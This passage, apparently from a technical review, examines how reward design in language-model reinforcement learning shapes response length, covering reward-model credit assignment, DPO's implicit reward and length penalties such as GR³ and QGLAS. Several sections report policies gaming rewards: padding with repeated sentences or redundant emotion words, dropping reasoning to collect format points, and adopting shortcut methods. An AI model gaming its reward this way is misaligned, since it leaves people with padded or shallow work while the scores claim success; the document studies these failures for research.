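One experiment suggests that a model can usually recover from an inserted error if it keeps reasoning. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false claim that it had made an error, followed by a wrong answer. When the model then answered immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false claim. The later reasoning corrected nearly all of the damage, although in an ordinary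 chain of reasoning there might have been nothing to correct. The model may also have redone the calculation instead of checking it, and its own mistakes may be harder to notice than an inserted one.

Suppressing the words associated with checking seems to do little harm. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the same 1.5-billion-parameter model much less likely to write "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, while responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%.

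They also found that these words lead to repetition. Adding one "wait" to a response that had none made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. But the model could still check its work without writing "wait", so the experiment doesn't show that verification is useless. Ding and colleagues also report that wrong responses contain twice as many of these words as right ones. This is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't account for problem difficulty.

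### Scoring an unfinished answer with a reward model

The same decomposition can show where a reward model's score comes from. Researchers score the beginning of an answer, add a segment and score it again:

credit for segment j = r(x, y₁…yⱼ) − r(x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yⱼ are the segments so far. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the capital of Italy. For the answer "It is Rome", the score drops during "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". If the answer begins with "Rome" and adds that it is also known as The Eternal City, the score falls at first and partly recovers once the added fact proves correct. The one-word answer gets the highest final score. This reward model evidently doesn't pay for filler, at least on this question.

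The next table shows how a reward with a length bias would differ, using invented scores for an answer about combining two medicines, split into 50-token segments. The biased reward adds 0.006 points per token, roughly the rate at which reward rose with length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run.

| Segment | Credit without length bias | Credit with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | +0.8 | +1.1 |
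| Warns about high doses | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Repeats the answer | 0 | +0.3 |
| Offers further help | 0 | +0.3 |

The biased score keeps rising at the same rate through text that adds no new information. Half of the 2.4 points come from length. Researchers could test whether filler raises the score by inserting different amounts of it and checking whether the score rises with the number of tokens. The rise may level off in longer answers, as it did for the reward models that Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained.

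But scores for unfinished answers can be misleading. An ordinary reward model is trained only on complete answers, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain its scores for partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give partial answers arbitrary scores. A score might drop in the middle of a sentence only because the sentence is incomplete.

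The paper also proposes training on partial answers, labelling each one as preferred if the complete answer was preferred. Early text still provides little information. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) finds that the scores of preferred and rejected answers differ less when the excerpts are short, and it gives short excerpts less weight in training.

In practice, partial scores can still predict final ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, their correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. The later figure is high partly because the partial answer by then contains much of the text that determines the final score. A high correlation also doesn't show that the changes in score from one segment to the next are accurate, since adding the same 0.3 points for every segment of filler wouldn't affect it.

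The earlier problem returns if a reward model is trained to score partial answers consistently. If each partial score is the expected final score, the average change in score is zero over the responses that define that expectation. The change can still show how a particular sentence affected a particular answer. To measure average progress, researchers would need to cut answers where they could reasonably end and score each one as if it were finished, which is equivalent to forcing an answer.

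### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, the rest divides exactly into a reward for each token:

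rₜ = β log[π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

A token gets positive credit if training made it more likely and negative credit if training made it less likely. This credit measures what the policy learned to write, but it doesn't measure whether the token improved the answer.

The implicit reward also tends to rise with length in the policy's own responses. The expected reward added at each token is β times the KL divergence between the trained and starting models' next-token probabilities, which is never negative. Suppose the starting model has a 50% chance of ending an answer at a given point, and the trained model has a 10% chance. If β is 0.1 and the other probabilities keep their proportions, any token that continues the answer gets about +0.06, while the end token gets −0.16. The average credit at that point is about +0.04, even if everything after it is padding. Positive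 average credit shows that training changed the policy's behaviour, but not that people valued the extra text.

### Token significance and the deep-thinking ratio

Other methods score individual tokens without using the reward. In *Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to compress prompts scores each token by how much it seems to contribute to the meaning of the text. Tokens that score below a threshold count as insignificant, and training penalises the policy for writing them.

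The labels agreed fairly well with human ones on 100 samples, with an average F1 score of 0.85 (F1 combines precision and recall). But the human annotators mostly marked numbers, formulas and key steps as significant, and linking words as insignificant. They judged whether a token looked informative, not whether it affected the answer, so a number in a useless calculation would count as significant. The theoretical guarantee given by Liu, Cao and colleagues depends on the assumption that insignificant tokens carry almost no information about the answer.

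The method shortened responses. On MATH-500, ordinary PPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 81.4% accuracy with 2,771 tokens, while the full method reached 82.2% with 894. The full method also changes its treatment of significant tokens during training, so these figures don't isolate the value of the labels. The significance-aware reward alone gave 81.4% with 1,734 tokens, and removing the distinction between the two kinds of token gave 79.8% with 1,666. On a set of questions that require theorems, removing the distinction gave slightly higher accuracy and shorter responses.

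The share of significant tokens on MATH-500 rose only from 71% to 75%. Together with the average lengths, these shares imply that roughly two thirds of the removed tokens were significant. Accuracy didn't fall, so many tokens scored as significant were evidently not needed for the answer.

The deep-thinking ratio measures something else again, how late in the network the model settles on each token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, convert the model's internal state at every layer into probabilities for the next token. They then compare these with the final layer's probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The prediction settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If cₜ is that layer for token t, and the network has L layers, the ratio for a response of T tokens is

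deep-thinking ratio = (1/T) × number of tokens with cₜ ≥ 0.85L

In a 36-layer model, this measure counts tokens that settle at layer 31 or later. Common words often settle early, while results after a plus or equals sign tend to settle late.

Chen, Peng and colleagues sorted responses into five groups by this ratio and correlated the groups' average ratios with their accuracy. Across 32 combinations of model settings and benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 when they sorted by length. The correlation was negative in two combinations, including −0.657 for a Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME. Correlations between five averages can be high even when individual responses vary widely. If the groups mixed questions of different difficulty, that could also have affected the result.

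In a second test, the researchers took 48 responses to the same question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME, a gpt-oss model scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% when all 48 were counted, and used about half the tokens. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and longer excerpts did no better. The ratio can help to choose promising responses, but this result doesn't show which later tokens made them correct.

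The ratio doesn't split the reward among tokens. A token that settles late can still belong to a wrong step, and the tokens' values don't add up to the gain in accuracy. Because the ratio divides by length, adding tokens that settle early lowers it even if all the useful reasoning remains.

### One method for both kinds of training

None of these studies applies the same decomposition to both RLHF and training with a verifiable reward. Qu et al. and Zhou et al. measure forced answers to mathematics problems. The studies of reward models score unfinished text, but they don't track a policy through training to see which segments account for its rising reward.

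For a direct comparison, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with a reward model and the other with a checker. They would cut responses from before and after training at natural stopping points and treat each excerpt as finished. They would record the reward model's score for the first copy and forced-answer accuracy for the second. Because these measures use different scales, they would compare the share of the total gain that each segment contributes. They would also need an independent judgement of the first copy's answers, because a reward model with a length bias would score padding as an improvement.

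## Does the kind of reward settle the matter?

The kind of reward does not fully determine whether a policy learns to pad or to reason. The evidence so far links learned rewards to padding and verifiable rewards to reasoning, but policies have also earned verifiable rewards with repetition and lists of synonyms, and policies trained with reward models have become more concise without losing judged quality. It is more useful to ask how much another token adds to the reward, which depends on the details of the reward formula.

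### Length exploits under verifiable rewards

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, made length part of a reward for mathematics. A program still checked the final answer, but correct responses scored higher when they were short, and wrong ones lost fewer points when they were long. They wanted the policy to think longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. With enough training, responses to hard questions did get longer, but the policy lengthened them by repeating itself instead of learning to solve the questions.

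The checker rejected wrong answers, but the reward formula penalized long failures less than short ones. When a policy has almost no chance of solving a problem, repeating a sentence reduces the penalty as much as adding a new idea, and is easier. GRPO unintentionally creates similar incentives when it divides by response length. Yeo and colleagues limited the repetition by separately penalizing repeated sequences of words.

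A reward can also pay for length without mentioning it. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it, using any words it liked. A program compared the list with human labels. It first merged synonyms, then grouped related emotions with the help of emotion wheels, which are diagrams that sort specific emotions under broader ones. For a single clip and a single wheel, the score was

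F1 = 2h / (p + t)

where p is the number of different groups the model named, t is the number in the human labels, and h is the number that appear in both. The full reward averaged the scores from five wheels.

The policy learned to write long lists full of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while more words give more chances to match a label. Under the scoring formula, adding a word that has probability q of matching another label raises the expected score whenever q is greater than half the current F1. Suppose the labels cover two groups and the model has named one of them correctly, for a score of 0.67. Adding three synonyms would leave the score unchanged, but adding a word from a new group with only a 40% chance of being right would raise the expected score to 0.70.

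They tried multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks once the list has more words than there are human labels. The table gives the factor for a list of six words and three labels, and the trained model's score on a test set.

| Penalty | Factor for six words and three labels | Test score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
| Ratio of logarithms | 0.61 | 68.05 | No |
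| Ratio of word counts | 0.50 | 67.79 | No |
| One divided by (excess words + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | No |

A model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so nearly all of the improvement remained when the lists were short. The extra words added less than one point, and even that is doubtful as an improvement because the test used the same scoring method as the reward. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training.

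This growth was in the answer, in a version of the model that wrote no chain of thought. That version scored higher than the one that reasoned first. Lian and colleagues suggest that the reasoning examples used in earlier training were noisy and that the reasoning distracted the model from the task. Reinforcement learning produced padding even though a program checked the result, and reasoning was of little use for the task.

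### When the policy stops reasoning

A policy can also exploit a reward by writing less. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave a model a research goal and two ideas, and asked which idea would do better on a benchmark. They took the correct answers from published leaderboards. The reward was 3 points for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one. The model also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it used the reasoning tags, and another half point for labelling its answer.

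They trained Qwen3-8B directly on this reward with DAPO. At around 23,000 to 24,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward fell sharply. Length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The policy wrote only what it needed to earn the format and prediction points, with no reasoning.

Nothing in the reward favoured the initial growth. The most likely reason for the fall in reward is that responses hit the 3,600-token limit before giving an answer, which would lose them points for both correctness and format. Any response that finished early would then have had a large advantage over the others in its group. This explanation would account for both the speed of the collapse and the recovery, but the paper doesn't test it.

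Mule and colleagues call the outcome a clear case of reward hacking. The policy did hack the format reward, but there is little sign that it hacked the correctness reward. The half point for the tags was supposed to encourage reasoning, and the policy received it without any. The 3 points were for predicting the better idea, and the recovery in reward suggests that the policy predicted about as well as before. Leaving out reasoning that doesn't improve a prediction saves computation and doesn't harm anyone who only wants the prediction. But the researchers also wanted justifications that people could read, which a nine-token response doesn't provide.

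Other results in the paper suggest that the task didn't need written reasoning. A model fine-tuned to output only the label was right on 77.1% of test pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model chose the same idea in both orders. The run trained directly with DAPO scored 72.7%, although the paper doesn't say at which stage of training. A policy that first learned from examples of reasoning, and kept reasoning throughout training, scored 71.4%. On pairs from outside language processing, however, that policy scored 48.4%, against 45.7% for the label-only model, so reasoning may help somewhat on unfamiliar material.

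Written reasoning did not protect policies from a superficial bias toward longer descriptions. The run trained directly with DAPO, which skipped reasoning, was right 78.7% of the time when the better idea had the longer description and 66.3% when it had the shorter one. The policy that kept reasoning had almost the same gap, at 77.4% against 64.7%, while the label-only model's gap was under three points.

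Mule and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty, but the policy repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. A minimum length doesn't ensure that the added text contributes to the answer. Starting from examples of reasoning worked better, because it gave reinforcement learning coherent traces to reinforce. Even then, the traces stayed coherent under DAPO but shrank under Dr. GRPO and often became superficial, for instance calling the preferred idea "more recent" when the prompt contained no dates. Accuracy was 71.4% in both cases, so the correctness reward could not distinguish good justifications from bad ones.

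### A reward that pushes length both ways

Developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer, which makes the reasoning harder to skip but also encourages longer responses. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about speech, music and other sounds in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. A program checked the final answer and the format. A judge model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, listened to the recording and checked the reasoning against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as whether the reasoning rests on evidence in the audio.

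The rubric changed during training. At each step the judge compared the policy's responses and proposed criteria that separated the better ones from the worse. The method dropped any criterion that all the responses met or all failed, since it couldn't affect their relative advantages. This kept the reward informative, but it also meant that there was always something more for the reasoning to cover. Yu and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this with redundant, circular or invented reasoning. Their full reward therefore includes a term for length:

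reward = outcome score + γ × rubric score + δ × (1 − length / L)

Here L is a reference length, and γ and δ set the weights of the rubric and length terms. Adding n tokens to satisfy a criterion of weight w raises the reward if γw > δn/L. If γ and δ are equal, satisfying a criterion with a weight of 0.2 raises the reward as long as it takes fewer than 0.2L extra tokens. Text that satisfies no criterion and doesn't help the answer lowers the reward.

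Reasoning could keep growing without the length term, as long as it met more criteria. If the reward dropped the rubric term instead, the policy would gain by cutting any reasoning that didn't affect the final answer. Yu and colleagues report that length stabilized under the combined reward, rather than collapsing or growing without limit.

Even a small length penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two responses are both right and meet the same criteria, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, whether δ is large or tiny.

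This reward combines a checker with a learned judge, so the simple rule doesn't clearly predict how it will affect response length. Whether responses get longer or shorter depends on which component gives more reward for additional text.

### Reasoning models on open-ended tasks

Developers now also train reasoning models on requests with no single correct answer, such as writing, advice and conversation. DeepSeek did this in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. A reward model or a judge model scores the responses, and the policy may lengthen its reasoning, its answer or both.

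*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained two models this way, Qwen3-4B and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash. Training lasted 1,000 steps and used about 13,000 open-ended prompts covering instruction following, writing and decision support. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, a Skywork reward model scored them, and GSPO updated the policy.

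With no length control, responses grew by about 11% for Qwen and 10% for GLM, counting thinking and answer together. This is far less than the doubling in the 2023 WebGPT run. The scores GPT-4.1 gave as a judge rose much more, with Qwen going from 16.5 to 48.2 on creative writing and GLM from 47.5 to 80.6. Scores fell on IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a model follows precise instructions, from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM. Such a small change in length is unlikely to explain either the rise in judge scores or the fall on IFBench.

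### Shorter responses without lower quality

The obvious way to limit length is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that a response of ℓ tokens receives R − λℓ. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that this creates a shortcut, because a policy can raise its total reward by writing less even when its answers get no better. If every response in a group fails, the shortest one still gets a positive advantage. Length fell rapidly and task performance worsened at every value of λ they tried.

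Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

new reward = R / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses to the same prompt and α sets the strength of the penalty. A response with zero reward still gets zero however short it is, so there is nothing to gain from failing briefly. The penalty matters more as R rises. Using the group's own average allows longer responses on prompts that need them. Li and colleagues also calibrate α to keep the penalty from making the advantage of a typical high-quality response negative.

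GR³, which penalizes length, was tested with both kinds of reward. In an RLHF run on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode turned off, the reward rose as much as under ordinary GRPO, but responses used fewer tokens. Length grew moderately, then declined as the policy matured. This fits the idea that some early growth was useful and some later growth was not, although the length penalty could also produce such a curve.

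Weng and colleagues found that GR³ has a problem with graded scores. A checker gives right and wrong answers very different rewards, but a reward model may give several decent answers almost the same one. A modest adjustment for length can then turn a positive advantage negative, or the reverse. They applied GR³ at the same strength to a stored set of responses, first with the reward model's scores and then with those scores reduced to two values. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with graded scores and 0.30% with two-valued ones.

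Changing one response's reward also affects the others, because it changes the group average. If a response scores 0.01 above average and brevity bonuses for the others raise the average by 0.02, that response ends up below average even though its own reward is the same.

Their method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), leaves the rewards alone and adjusts the advantages afterwards:

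new advantage = quality advantage + λ × h

The value h lies between 0 and 1, and is above zero only if the response already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average positive-advantage response in its group. The bonus therefore can't turn a bad response into a good one, and it doesn't penalize a long response that scored well. The scale λ shrinks when the good responses differ clearly in quality and grows when they are nearly equal, so brevity matters mainly in choosing between responses of similar quality.

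The next table applies both methods to four invented responses. For GR³, α is 0.5. For QGLAS, h reaches 1 when a response is 40% shorter than the reference, and the two settings that bound the strength of the bonus are 0.2 and 0.4.

| Quality score | Length (tokens) | Advantage from quality alone | With GR³ | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 | +1.10 | +0.75 | +1.10 |
| 0.8 | 800 | +0.73 | +0.81 | +1.04 |
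| 0.5 | 300 | −0.37 | +0.09 | −0.37 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | −1.46 | −1.66 | −1.46 |

GR³ gives the mediocre 300-token response a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely. QGLAS rewards the concise good response without reinforcing the mediocre one.

Weng and colleagues then trained policies with each method and compared them at similar lengths. They included GRLC, which Nvidia introduced with its Nemotron 3 Nano model and which also adjusts rewards before computing advantages. The scores are averages over IFBench, a set of hard prompts and a set of creative writing tasks.

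| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS cut length by about 32% and kept 102.0% of the average improvement for Qwen and 98.4% for GLM. GR³ kept 75.5% for Qwen and 70.2% for GLM. QGLAS's developers ran these comparisons, but they tested several strengths of each method on Qwen, and QGLAS kept more of the improvement wherever the two methods' response lengths overlapped.

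QGLAS scored lower than quality-only training on some tasks, which the averages don't show. It scored higher on creative writing, by 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.2 for GLM, but about one point lower on IFBench and on the hard prompts. Shorter responses may improve creative writing but lower scores on other tasks. Length control also did not reverse the decline in instruction following.

The token counts also show that most of the length QGLAS removed was there before reinforcement learning. Quality-only training added 415 tokens to Qwen's average response, while QGLAS removed 1,362. The starting model was therefore already writing text that could be cut without lowering the judge's scores. The counts combine thinking and answers, so they don't show whether QGLAS shortened the thinking, the answers or both.

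### How length penalties encourage shortcuts

A length penalty favours methods that take fewer steps, as well as more concise wording. A policy asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text could check every word or skim each paragraph. If skimming finds the right number often enough, a reward for short correct responses will favour skimming, even though it misses more mistakes.

One common penalty applies only to correct responses and measures length against the rest of the group:

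reward = 1 − λ × s((ℓ − ℓ̄) / σ_ℓ)

where σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the group's lengths and s is the logistic function. A wrong response gets zero. Suppose a careful method is right 95% of the time, and its responses are one standard deviation longer than average. A shortcut produces responses one standard deviation shorter. With λ at 0.2, the shortcut earns a higher expected reward as long as it is right more than about 86% of the time. Once the policy adopts it, the average length falls, and an even shorter method can gain the same kind of bonus. Accuracy can therefore fall in several steps, each of which looks worthwhile under the reward.

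Li and colleagues compared this penalty with GR³ and with fixed length limits on mathematics problems, after 800 training steps each.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| 8,000-token limit | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Relative penalty, λ = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
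| Relative penalty, λ = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The relative penalty left AIME accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems by 11 points at the weak setting and nearly 27 at the strong one. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems. The policy trained with a 4,000-token limit wrote responses of similar length on MATH-500 and scored 86.5%, so writing less didn't have to cause this loss.

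The drop at the weak setting is surprising, since a λ of 0.01 can change the reward of a correct response by at most 0.01. GRPO's normalisation could explain it by amplifying small differences in reward. On easy problems, most groups contain only correct responses, whose rewards differ only by length. On hard problems, groups usually contain both right and wrong responses, and correctness affects the reward much more than length does. But GR³ would also favour shorter responses when every answer in a group is correct, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The relative penalty also measures length in standard deviations, which may increase the drop. If all the responses in a group are about the same length, one that is ten tokens longer can lose as much reward as one that is a thousand tokens longer in a more varied group.

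Fixed token limits instead hurt performance on the hard problems, lowering AIME accuracy by 6 to 9 points while leaving MATH-500 accuracy almost unchanged. A developer who tested the relative penalty only on the AIME, or the token limits only on MATH-500, would have concluded that shortening responses did not reduce accuracy.
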